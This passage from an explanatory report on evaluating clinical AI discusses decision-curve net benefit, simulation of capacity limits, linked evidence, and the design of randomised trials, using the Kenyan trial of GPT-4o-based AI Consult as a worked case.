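Decision curves usually compare a model with treating everyone and treating nobody, but the real alternative is often a clinician's judgment. At the invented hospital described earlier, the model makes 80 correct flags and 180 wrong ones per 1,000 patients, which gives it a net benefit of 0.035 at a threshold of 20%. But the clinicians had already recognised 50 of the ill patients. Suppose they would also have treated 40 patients who did not have the condition. Their net benefit is 0.05 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.04, which is higher than the model's.

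The model can still help if clinicians use it to find patients they missed. Suppose they act on 18 new correct flags but also treat 60 more patients whom the model flagged wrongly. The total is then 68 true positives and 100 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.043. Installing the model has added 0.003, less than a tenth of the gain expected from its own score.

The calculation for the model alone assumes that clinicians treat everyone above the threshold and nobody below it. If they recognised more false alarms and treated only 20 of the wrongly flagged patients instead of 60, the net benefit would be 0.053, and the gain from the model would be 0.013. Researchers can take such rates from a reader study and put them into the formula.

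### Limited staff and appointments

Model A's score also depends on the hospital being able to treat all 190 patients the model flags. Suppose a specialist has to see each of them before treatment and can see only 50 per 1,000 patients. If the clinic picks 50 flagged patients at random, about 18 of those flagged by Model A will be ill, compared with about 13 for Model B. Net benefit then drops to 0.011 for A and 0.004 for B, because flagged patients who don't get an appointment don't benefit.

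Researchers can study more complicated limits by simulation. In *APLUS*, Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues (2023) describe software that runs a model inside a simulated clinic. They applied it to screening for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, at Stanford Health Care. According to APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)*, the team had risk scores from three models, with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81, for 4,452 patients whose true diagnosis they knew. The software simulates 500 days, with about 35 of these patients visiting each day.

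The tutorial compares two ways of using the predictions. In one, an alert appears in the record during the patient's visit and the doctor may act on it. In the other, a team of nurses reviews all the day's predictions and decides whom to refer. The nurses can take the patients with the highest scores or pick at random from those above a cutoff. Taking the highest scores makes better use of a model that ranks patients well. Alerts don't allow this because they reach doctors one at a time, so nobody can compare the patients.

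In the tutorial's example of the alert system, doctors read 80% of alerts and order a test for 95% of the patients concerned. Of the patients they then refer to a specialist, 80% complete the follow-up. The product of these rates is about 61%, which is the share of correctly flagged patients needing a specialist who try to book an appointment. If doctors overrode 96% of the alerts, the highest rate in the research the tutorial cites, the share would be 3%. The specialist sees two patients a day, three days a week, which gives six places a week for about 245 visitors, and patients give up after waiting 30 days. Adding a clinic day may therefore matter more than raising the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96.

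The tutorial multiplies each patient's remaining years by a number between 0 and 1. A patient with moderate disease gets 0.85 without treatment and 0.90 with medicine, while a healthy person who takes the medicine unnecessarily drops from 1 to 0.95. The gain and the loss are equal, which implies starting medicine when the probability of disease is above 50%. Surgery raises a patient with severe disease from 0.60 to 0.68 but lowers a healthy person from 1 to 0.70, which implies a threshold of 79%. An alert can reasonably have a much lower threshold because it leads first to a simple test.

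The simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about people. It assumes that doctors ignore alerts at random, but real doctors might ignore mostly incorrect alerts or mostly useful ones. It also assumes that the specialist always makes the best decision, which overstates every model's benefit equally.

Simulation can also show that a model isn't worth building. *Many happy returns* (2024) simulated a hospital blood bank, where issued platelets sometimes come back unused, before training a real model to predict those returns. The simulation used hypothetical models of different accuracy, including a perfect one, to test whether even perfect predictions would help much. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, by Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, simulated a clinician who uses predictions of readmission to choose patients over time. *Computable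 Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, an August 2026 protocol for finding people with an inherited disorder of connective tissue, plans an APLUS simulation before its team commits resources to deployment.

*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from hospital records how intensive care patients' conditions change. Its developers caution that because it learned what happened under past care, it can estimate queues and bed use but not how a delay changes a patient's chance of survival. To estimate that, researchers also need evidence about the treatment itself.

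### Linking accuracy to the effect of treatment

Linked evidence combines a tool's accuracy with the treatment's effect in trials. If treatment lowers an ill patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points after allowing for side effects, Model A's net benefit of 0.04 is equivalent to averting 2 deaths per 1,000 patients. That figure already accounts for the harm to the 120 healthy patients.

Public bodies that advise on which medical tests to pay for differ on whether to accept such estimates. According to *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of their guidance, England's NICE and its counterparts in the US, Australia and the Netherlands allow linked evidence, as a written chain of argument or as a mathematical model. Germany's and Sweden's agencies mainly want direct evidence of better health, and the German agency commissions new research when there is none.

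The step between the test result and the treatment is often the weakest. Researchers commonly ask doctors for a treatment plan before a test and again after it. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, warn that doctors may plan surgery too readily before the test because they know they can revise the plan. A US registry of PET scans for cancer found that the scan changed the planned treatment in more than a third of patients. But changed plans may not lead to different treatment. In the lung cancer trial described earlier, just as many patients had surgery with the scan as without it.

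There is also evidence that the whole chain is unreliable. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which covers checklists and scores that help doctors diagnose, cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests. In those trials, a test's effect on later testing and treatment did not predict whether patients did better, and accuracy was a poor guide to clinical usefulness. Random error may explain some of this, since trials of tests are often too small to measure patient outcomes precisely, which would hide a real correlation. Still, anyone who relies on linked evidence has to defend each link in the particular case.

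### When accuracy is enough

Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes explained in 2006 when a health system can rely on a new test's accuracy and skip the trial. The new test has to find the same kind of cases as the old one, and trials must already have shown that treatment helps those cases. Patients then get the care they would have had anyway, so researchers only need to check that the new test makes no more mistakes than the old one.

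The expected benefit is harder to calculate when a new test finds more cases. The old test missed these extra patients, so they were not enrolled in the treatment trials, and they may have a milder form of the disease. In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues give the example of CT scans for blood clots in the lung, which are more sensitive than the older kind of scan. They say we then have to assume that treatment cuts the risk by a similar proportion in the new cases, and that those patients are at enough risk for the benefit to exceed the harm.

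The treatment can pass the first test and still fail the second. Suppose a blood thinner halves the risk of dying from a clot but causes fatal bleeding in 1% of patients. For patients with a 20% risk of dying from the clot, it prevents 10 deaths per 100 and causes 1. For patients with tiny clots and a 1% risk, it prevents half a death per 100 and still causes 1. Treating the tiny clots would kill more people than it saved, even though the CT scan would be right about all of them.

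Software that replaces a human reader comes closest to meeting the conditions. If it grades the same eye photographs on the same scale as a person would and sends patients to the same clinic, only the reading has changed. A head-to-head study measures the reading directly, so such studies provide their strongest evidence in this case. Staub and colleagues add that researchers must rule out a clinically important difference in patients' care before concluding that such a test leaves it unchanged. A small study that finds no significant difference cannot do this.

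Two readers who find similar numbers of cancers may also find them in different patients. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers in a breast screening programme and the software finds 85. If only 70 of these are the same cancers, the software misses 10 that the radiologist finds and finds 15 that the radiologist misses. Suppose the 10 are fast-growing and early treatment would prevent death in 30% of them, while the 15 are slow-growing and it would prevent death in 2%. Replacing the radiologist would then lose 3 lives and save 0.3 on average, although the software has the higher sensitivity. Researchers can guard against this in a paired study by reporting the type and stage of the cancers that only one reader found. Screening trials such as MASAI can also track the women's later outcomes.

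The human reader may also do useful things that the study did not score. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may notice a broken rib or phone the ward about something urgent. Clinicians may also trust a software report less than a colleague's and repeat the scan. A hospital can check for these effects in a few weeks of using the software, which is much cheaper than running a trial that measures deaths.

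Most decision support is further from meeting the conditions. A sepsis alert that works as intended identifies patients earlier than their doctors would, so trials of treatment for recognised sepsis may not apply to those patients. The doctor who receives the alert may also already suspect sepsis, or may not respond.

### Research on treatment and its outcomes

These calculations depend on knowing what treatment does for the patients a tool finds. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes. They examined 789 studies classed as concerning treatment in an earlier review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Only 180 actually focused on treatment and could serve as reusable benchmarks, and only 16 of those used real patients' outcomes. In 702 of the 789, the correct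 answers came from guidelines or human opinion.

Kaul and Khurshid show how such answers can be wrong. They wrote a multiple-choice question about a published case in which the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor cleared up a woman's pancreatitis, then ran the automated checks that one benchmark used to validate its answers against drug labels. The checks accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer because labels cover approved uses, and this was not one.

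They also criticise the use of agreement with doctors as a measure of truth. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by clinicians, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether each of 5,105 answers was factually accurate. GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other. All three gave the same verdict on 3,380 answers. If those verdicts were all correct, GPT-4.1's judgements could be anywhere from 66% to 100% accurate, depending on who was right about the rest.

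Kaul and Khurshid want researchers to test whether models can predict the results of past randomised experiments. They acknowledge that trials can be small, lose participants or enrol unusual patients, and that a model's training data may have included the results. They would let researchers keep working on diagnosis and other intermediate tasks, but want them to estimate, at least roughly, how much treatment outcomes would improve if models did better on those tasks. Their count covers language models, but research on imaging AI has had a similar gap. Fasterholdt, Naghavi-Behzad and colleagues (2022), in *Value assessment of artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, found 86 papers on the value of imaging AI from 2016 to 2020, of which only 15 assessed an actual tool.

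Earlier trials of AI tools can also help researchers estimate the effect of new ones. *Just Trial Once* (2025) describes a method for this and tests it on a simulated cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, such as wards, to a tool or to usual care. The simulated patients fall into four types, numbered 0 to 3. One arm has no alerts, another has alerts for type 1, and a third has alerts for types 2 and 3. The method estimates a range for survival under a new model that alerts for types 1, 2 and 3, and even the bottom of that range is higher than survival in any arm. The estimate is less certain for a model that alerts for types 0 and 1, because no arm had alerts for type 0.

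## How randomised trials of clinical AI are designed

A randomised trial tests a tool in use, so researchers do not have to estimate its benefit from its accuracy and the effect of treatment. Chance determines whether each patient gets care with or without the tool. The two groups are then alike except for chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the tool.

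### What to randomise

Most trials randomise individual people. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease and stroke. Of the 27 that ran two arms side by side, 22 assigned individuals and 5 assigned groups. Randomising individuals works well when the software analyses one person's scan and the doctor learns nothing from it that would change how they treat the next person.

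Alerts and chatbots are hard to confine to one arm of a trial. A doctor who gets sepsis alerts for half her patients may start looking harder for sepsis in the other half. Those control patients then get some of the tool's benefit, and the measured difference between the arms shrinks. Researchers call this contamination. If the tool would raise the share of patients who get the right treatment from 60% to 70%, but contamination lifts the control arm to 65%, the trial will find half of the true effect.

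Cluster-randomised trials are the usual way to limit contamination between trial arms. The Kenyan trial of a language model, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. It randomised clinicians rather than patients because the researchers thought that a clinician could not realistically switch between using the tool and not using it from one patient to the next. Some contamination still occurred. A configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, and in 306 visits the patient saw more than one clinical officer.

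In a hospital, even the clinician may be too small a unit to randomise. *Study protocol for an international, multicentre stepped-wedge cluster randomised trial* describes a trial of a smartphone app to guide antibiotic prescribing. The team chose to randomise wards and specialties rather than patients or physicians because many physicians look after the same patient and teams often make prescribing decisions together, so nobody could tell whose decision the app had influenced.

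Researchers can also randomise days. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) describes a Taiwanese trial of software that looks for heart attacks in electrocardiograms. On randomly chosen days, the cardiologist on duty received a text message about each suspected case, and on the other days care went on as usual. The same cardiologists could work on both kinds of day, but they would learn little from a message about one patient that applied to the next, so the messages probably had little effect on care on the other days.

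Randomising groups of patients can leave the arms unbalanced. A Kenyan trial randomised only 103 clinicians, so chance could easily put more of one arm's patients in clinics where treatment fails more often. At one clinic, 585 patients saw control clinicians and 90 saw clinicians with the tool, while at another the figures were 401 and 1,088. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of control patients. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the data were also compatible with no effect.

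### Switching groups one after another

A health system introducing a tool often cannot start everywhere at once. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group begins with usual care and switches to the tool at a randomly chosen time. The table shows an invented trial with four hospitals, in which the tool has no effect but deaths are falling at every hospital for other reasons.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
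|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Usual care | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Hospital B | Usual care | Usual care | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Hospital C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Tool | Tool |
| Hospital D | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Tool |
| Death rate at every hospital | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The death rate averages 5.5% over the ten entries marked "usual care" and 4.5% over the ten marked "tool". The tool has no effect, but it appears to cut deaths by one percentage point because most of the usual-care data come from early in the trial, when the death rate was higher. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* calls this difference in calendar time a characteristic feature of the design.

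Statisticians therefore estimate the trend and remove it. This is easy in the example, since hospitals with and without the tool have identical death rates in every period. But if Hospital A had also opened a new intensive care unit in period 2 and its deaths had fallen faster than the others', an analysis that assumed one trend for all four hospitals would attribute part of the drop to the tool. Hemming and Taljaard (2020) argue in *Reflection on modern methods* that, for this reason, a stepped-wedge trial is at greater risk of bias than a trial whose arms run side by side, other things being equal. The risk is greatest when the groups are few and dissimilar.

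*Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that the design is statistically more efficient than an ordinary cluster-randomised trial, because it compares each group with itself. It can also show how the effect changes over time, which is useful when staff need months to get used to the software.

*Changing diagnostic criteria for gestational diabetes in Sweden*, a trial protocol, recommends the stepped-wedge design for changes whose benefits probably outweigh their harms. Trials of clinical AI are often meant to find out whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Also, once the last group has switched, no control group remains for detecting a harm that takes a year to appear. The design makes most sense when a health system has already decided to install a tool and has to connect many sites one by one. Ong and colleagues found two stepped-wedge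 trials among their 31, and one of them, of software that detects blocked arteries in stroke patients, had only 243 patients.

### What to compare the tool with

The control arm usually receives standard care, as it did in 36 of the 39 trials reviewed in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022). This comparison is useful to a hospital deciding whether to install a product, but it does not show whether any benefit came from the AI itself.

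Ong and colleagues' review includes a trial in persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that doctors can treat by destroying small areas of heart tissue. Both arms had the standard procedure, which electrically isolates the veins that carry blood from the lungs to the heart. In the AI arm, doctors also destroyed areas that the software selected. Those patients had fewer recurrences, but the trial could not show whether this was because the software selected the right areas or because destroying more tissue helps wherever it is done.

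To isolate the AI's contribution, researchers have to give the control arm everything except the AI. For example, they could compare the Hypotension Prediction Index with an ordinary alarm, or a patient-coaching app with a version that lacks the AI. Lam and colleagues found only three trials with a control of this kind, of which two used a sham version of the treatment and one used an app without AI.

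*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) counted 58 trials that compared clinicians with AI help to clinicians without it, 20 that compared an AI system with routine care, and 8 that compared AI alone with clinicians.

Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University in Australia want studies to combine these comparisons. Their *Science* commentary, "AI can reason like a physician; what comes next?", responds to the emergency-room study by Brodeur and colleagues. According to Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), they argue that better patient outcomes must be the measure of success. In The Medical Republic's *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare*, Cornelisse described comparing AI alone, clinicians without AI, and clinicians with AI, then checking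 whether the tools improve patient outcomes.

Such a trial could test Emanuel's claim that doctors will make good AI worse, but the arm with AI alone would be difficult to run. If a doctor can overrule dangerous advice, that arm tests supervised AI instead. Without that doctor, an ethics committee will want strong evidence of safety before approving the trial. Researchers could start with decisions where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as adjusting the dose of a blood pressure drug within set limits.

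### Endpoints and sample size

Researchers have to name a primary endpoint, the result on which they will judge the trial, and this choice largely determines its size. For an endpoint that either happens or doesn't, a rough formula is

n per arm ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average event rate across the two arms and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. With n patients in each arm, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times p(1 − p)/d².

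| Goal | p | d | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise correct treatment from 60% to 70% | 0.65 | 0.10 | about 360 |
| Cut deaths from 5.0% to 4.5% | 0.0475 | 0.005 | about 29,000 |
| The same cut in deaths, randomising groups of 100 patients | 0.0475 | 0.005 | about 58,000 |

The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it is designed to detect. Other things being equal, if a tool's effect on a process measure is ten times its effect on a patient outcome, a trial of the process measure needs about a hundredth as many patients. Trials that randomise whole wards need more patients, because patients on one ward tend to resemble each other and each additional patient adds less information. Statisticians therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients in each group and ρ is the correlation between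 them. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99.

Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs, by a factor of 1/(1 − c)² if a share c of the benefit leaks into the control arm. Randomising individual patients despite contamination therefore takes fewer of them than randomising groups of 100, as long as c is below about 29%. But the trial will then underestimate the benefit, whereas a cluster-randomised trial without contamination will not.

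Adding a third arm to a two-arm trial can increase the number of patients needed by more than half. Suppose 60% of patients get the right treatment under usual care, 70% from clinicians with AI and 75% from AI alone. Comparing the first two arms requires about 360 patients in each. Detecting the smaller difference between the second and third requires about 1,280 in each.

Few trials measure deaths because detecting a reduction usually takes more patients than they enrol. The median trial in Han and colleagues' review analysed 359 patients, or about 180 per arm. If 5% of patients would die without the tool, a trial that small could reliably detect a benefit only if the tool prevented nearly every death. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* reports, from Lam and colleagues' data, that 17.9% of trials had too few patients for their own purposes and another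 20.5% reported no sample-size calculation.

A trial of a tool that changes few patients' care needs a very large sample. The model at the invented hospital averted 0.9 deaths per 1,000 patients. If 5% of all patients there die, a trial would need about 930,000 patients per arm to detect that effect. Researchers can reduce this number by enrolling only the patients the model flags and showing the flag to clinicians for a random half of them. This leaves out the 740 in every 1,000 whose care the tool cannot change. If 10% of flagged patients die, the trial needs about 118,000 per arm, which is still more than most hospitals could enrol. The design is also open to contamination because it randomises patients.

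The Kenyan trial, which tested a real tool, had this problem. Its primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, and failures were rarer than the researchers had expected. They estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. To detect a drop from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 11,000 patients per arm before any allowance for clustering, and the trial had about 4,700. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, and simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in them. The team decided not to extend the study.

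More funding would not settle which endpoint to use in a trial of a language model in primary care. The model may help one patient with a rash and another with high blood pressure, so an endpoint specific to one disease misses most of its benefit. An endpoint that covers every patient depends mostly on factors the model doesn't affect.

A process measure is a reasonable compromise where earlier trials have firmly linked it to outcomes. Without that evidence, a small trial of a process measure can still show whether a larger trial is worth running. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* recommends trials large enough to measure deaths, or deaths combined with organ damage. It also recommends that researchers state in advance how they expect a tool to help and measure that step directly, as Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues also advise.

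### Model updates and blinding

The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that rate, enrolling 100,000 would take more than two years, and the model might be obsolete by then.

Researchers can freeze the model for the length of the trial, which makes the result easy to interpret, but the result may apply to a version that is no longer sold. They can instead let the developer update the product during the trial and evaluate it with its updates. The result is then an average over versions, which can hide a bad one. If the first version cut deaths by half a percentage point and its replacement raised them by the same amount, a trial split evenly between the two would find no effect. In a stepped-wedge trial, the last groups to switch may use only the newest version, so differences between versions are hard to separate from differences between hospitals.

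In either case, researchers need to record which version produced each output. Ong and colleagues found that trial reports often left out the algorithm's version. None of the 31 trials addressed data drift, the gradual change in patients, equipment or practice that can make a model less accurate.

Clinicians usually know whether they are using the tool. Of the 39 trials in Lam and colleagues' review, 16 were open-label, with nobody blinded, 9 were single-blind and 4 were double-blind. Blinding was not reported for the other 10. Doctors who know they are in the AI arm may try harder or order more tests, and outcome assessors who know the assignment may favour the result they hope for.

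Blinding is possible when both arms produce the same kind of output. In one trial, cardiologists reviewed initial estimates of how strongly the heart was pumping without knowing whether each came from AI or from one of the technicians who perform the scans. They substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the technicians'.

The choice of endpoint matters more when clinicians can't be blinded, because the number of diagnoses depends on how thoroughly patients are checked, while deaths are hard to miscount. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues describe a Chinese trial of a handheld ECG monitor for people who had been treated for atrial fibrillation. In the monitor arm, 64.2% of patients were recorded as free of the condition, compared with 78.9% in the control arm. Ong and colleagues report this as a significant improvement, since the trial's endpoint was the detection of recurrences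 and the monitor caught episodes that ordinary follow-up missed. Read as a patient outcome, the same figures would suggest that the monitor made patients worse.

### Randomising within routine care

A hospital's record system can assign patients or clinicians to a trial arm, show or hide the model's output, and supply the outcomes afterwards, which makes very large trials affordable. A British trial that trained staff to use AI stethoscopes covered 1,553,175 patients, 92% of all the patients in Ong and colleagues' review. The trial's endpoint was the number of newly recorded diagnoses of heart failure.

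Some randomised trials test a tool as clinicians would use it in practice. In a trial in Kenya, the advice appeared automatically while clinicians filled in the record, and they could ignore it. A finding of no benefit could therefore mean that the advice was poor or that clinicians ignored it. The distinction matters to a developer trying to improve the tool, but hardly to a health system deciding whether to buy it.

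Data from records have gaps. The Kenyan researchers could not link 13 visits to any record. A hospital's own files may also not show that a patient died at home or went to another hospital, so researchers need national death registers or follow-up calls.

Cluster randomisation also makes consent difficult. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials*, a review of trials that use electronic records, recommends it when contamination is likely or when it is cheaper or easier to run, but warns that it raises ethical concerns. A patient admitted to a ward that uses the software cannot easily decline it. Clinicians may not have consented either. In the Kenyan trial, 570 visits involved clinical officers who had not.

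### What the trials have measured

Randomised trials of AI were rare until recently. Lam and colleagues found one from 2009 and 38 from 2017 to mid-2021. Han and colleagues searched up to November 2023, with stricter rules about what counted as AI in clinical practice, and found 86. Their results by primary endpoint are below, where "not worse" refers to trials designed only to show that AI was not worse than the alternative by more than a set margin.

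| Primary endpoint | Trials | Better with AI | Not worse | No significant difference | Worse with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 34 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Care management | 18 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Clinical decisions | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 86 | 65 | 5 | 15 | 1 |

Counting both the "Better with AI" and "Not worse" columns, 70 trials (81%) had a favourable result. More than half of the trials measured how much disease the doctors or the software found. "Care management" includes surrogate endpoints, such as how long patients' blood sugar or blood pressure was in the target range. Some trials measured how patients felt, including one that found less pain after surgery when anaesthetists used a pain-monitoring system.

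Many of the trials were of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Thirty-seven trials were in gastroenterology, all of them testing software that analyses live video, and four groups had run 24 of these. Han and colleagues explain that the field relies on randomised trials because a doctor who finds a growth in the bowel usually removes it, so nobody can repeat the test on the same patient. Radiologists, by contrast, can read one scan with and without AI. Nearly all the endpoints were detection rates. A separate review of 21 colonoscopy trials found that AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase the detection of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most.

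Of the 52 trials that reported how long the work took, 18 found that AI saved time and 13 found that the work took longer with AI. Most of those 13 were in gastroenterology, while all five radiology trials found that AI saved time.

Hadida Barzilai and colleagues reviewed newer trials in heart care, searching up to November 2024, and found 11. They report that five improved clinical events, but they counted early diagnosis and taking medicine as prescribed among outcomes important to patients. They also say that improvements in endpoints such as death were less frequent than gains in efficiency, and often modest. None of the 11 trials collected patients' own reports of their health.

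Ong and colleagues updated their search in April 2026 and included stroke and patient apps, which is partly why they found 31 trials. Of these, 22 reported a significant effect on the primary endpoint. Only three used what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint, meaning death, a new vascular event such as a stroke, or the return of an illness. All three favoured AI, so the evidence on these endpoints is scarce but not mostly negative.

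The reviewers also pooled three trials of software that helps doctors interpret heart or brain scans. Major events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths occurred in 3.2% of patients with the software and 4.3% without it, a relative reduction of 26% (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%). About 93% of those patients came from one Chinese stroke trial, and removing any one trial made the result statistically non-significant. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Across the whole review, seven trials had a low risk of bias, and the median follow-up was six months, which is short for heart disease.

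### Publication bias

The 81% success rate may overstate how often these trials succeed, because trials that fail are less likely to appear in journals. Han and colleagues cite a search of the US trial registry that found 627 trials of AI tools, only nine of which had publications that were easy to find. Many of the others were probably still running, so these figures do not show how many failed trials went unpublished.

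An invented example shows how much selective publication could raise the share of favourable results. Suppose researchers run 100 trials, half of them on tools that work, and each trial of a working tool has an 80% chance of showing that it works. About 40 of these succeed, along with about one trial of a useless tool that succeeds by chance, so 41 trials are favourable and 59 are not. If journals publish all 41 but only one in six of the others, readers will see about 51 trials, 80% of them favourable. Nobody knows the real proportions. The high rate of favourable published trials may also partly reflect real benefits, since researchers tend to pick endpoints on which they expect to succeed, and marking polyps on a screen does help doctors find more of them.

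Statistical checks for missing trials need at least ten studies of the same outcome, and neither review of heart care had enough. Ong and colleagues add that some relevant trials existed only as preprints when they made their selection, and that favourable results may reach journals sooner. They could not find a registration for four of the 31 trials, so nobody can check whether those trials' published endpoints were the planned ones.

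Money may also influence which results appear. Industry developed the AI in 47 of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues judged that 7 of their 11 trials had a moderate to high risk of bias because the researchers or funders stood to gain from the tool.

A published trial that failed on its primary endpoint can still look successful because of its secondary endpoints. Of the 16 such trials in Han and colleagues' review, eight reported a significant improvement on a secondary endpoint. Some of those improvements may be real, but a tool with no effect, tested on ten independent secondary endpoints, has about a 22% chance of looking significantly better on at least one.

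## Trials of alerts and decision support

The Kenyan trial of a language model missed its primary endpoint but had good results on several secondary ones. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' performance. The researchers measured several of the steps between the software's output and the patient's recovery, so readers can see where the benefit was lost.

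### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The tool, AI Consult, is part of the electronic record at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. When a clinical officer finishes one field of the record and moves to the next, the software sends the entries to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. GPT-4o returns green if it finds no problem, yellow with advice for a minor problem, or red with advice for a serious one. Clinicians in the control arm used the same record system with the AI switched off.

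Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI tool. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note.

The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two of the physicians judged each reported event without knowing who had treated the patient. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

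Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which accounts for clinic and clinician. In the raw counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI.

### How the adjusted result can reverse the raw one

This can happen, for example, if one of two clinics treats sicker patients and most of its patients happen to see clinicians who have the tool.

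| | Control patients | Failures | Patients with AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,500 | 60 (4.0%) | 2,500 | 75 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2,500 | 20 (0.8%) | 1,500 | 9 (0.6%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 4,000 | 84 (2.1%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because a larger share of the AI patients attended the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic shows the benefit.

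This explanation is plausible because the Kenyan arms were very uneven within clinics, but the paper does not explain the reversal or list the number of failures at each clinic. The statistical model also gives busy clinicians less weight than a raw count does, so a few busy clinicians with many failures in the AI arm would raise the raw rate more than the adjusted one.

The trial's primary analysis adjusted for clinic, but if the direction of an effect depends on that adjustment, the evidence for the effect is weak. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not 14 independent findings, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

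The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports this as a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.49, just outside the interval, so the tool probably doesn't have an effect that large, though it could still prevent a third of failures or none.

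The result was imprecise mainly because the researchers had planned for a larger effect than the tool is likely to have. They partly attribute the imprecision to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control arm's 2.0% matches the rate in the sample-size calculation. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

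### What clinicians did with the serious alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged GPT-4o's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases. Even if the panel considered all 195 of those responses unjustified, it must have considered the response unjustified in at least 521 of the other 805 cases, where clinicians followed the advice partly or not at all. So the largest identifiable loss came after GPT-4o had given advice that the panel mostly considered good.

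The researchers also found little difference between the arms in how clinicians managed particular conditions. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics in the AI arm and 79% in the control arm. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with AI and 5.5% without it, and 17% and 24% of those patients, respectively, started treatment. None of these differences was statistically significant, and some groups were small. Clinicians with AI did classify fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, perhaps because the software had recognised that some patients already had it.

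Antibiotic spending was measurably lower with AI, by about $0.15 per patient after adjustment, while GPT-4o cost $0.04 per patient. This comparison excludes the cost of building and supporting the software.

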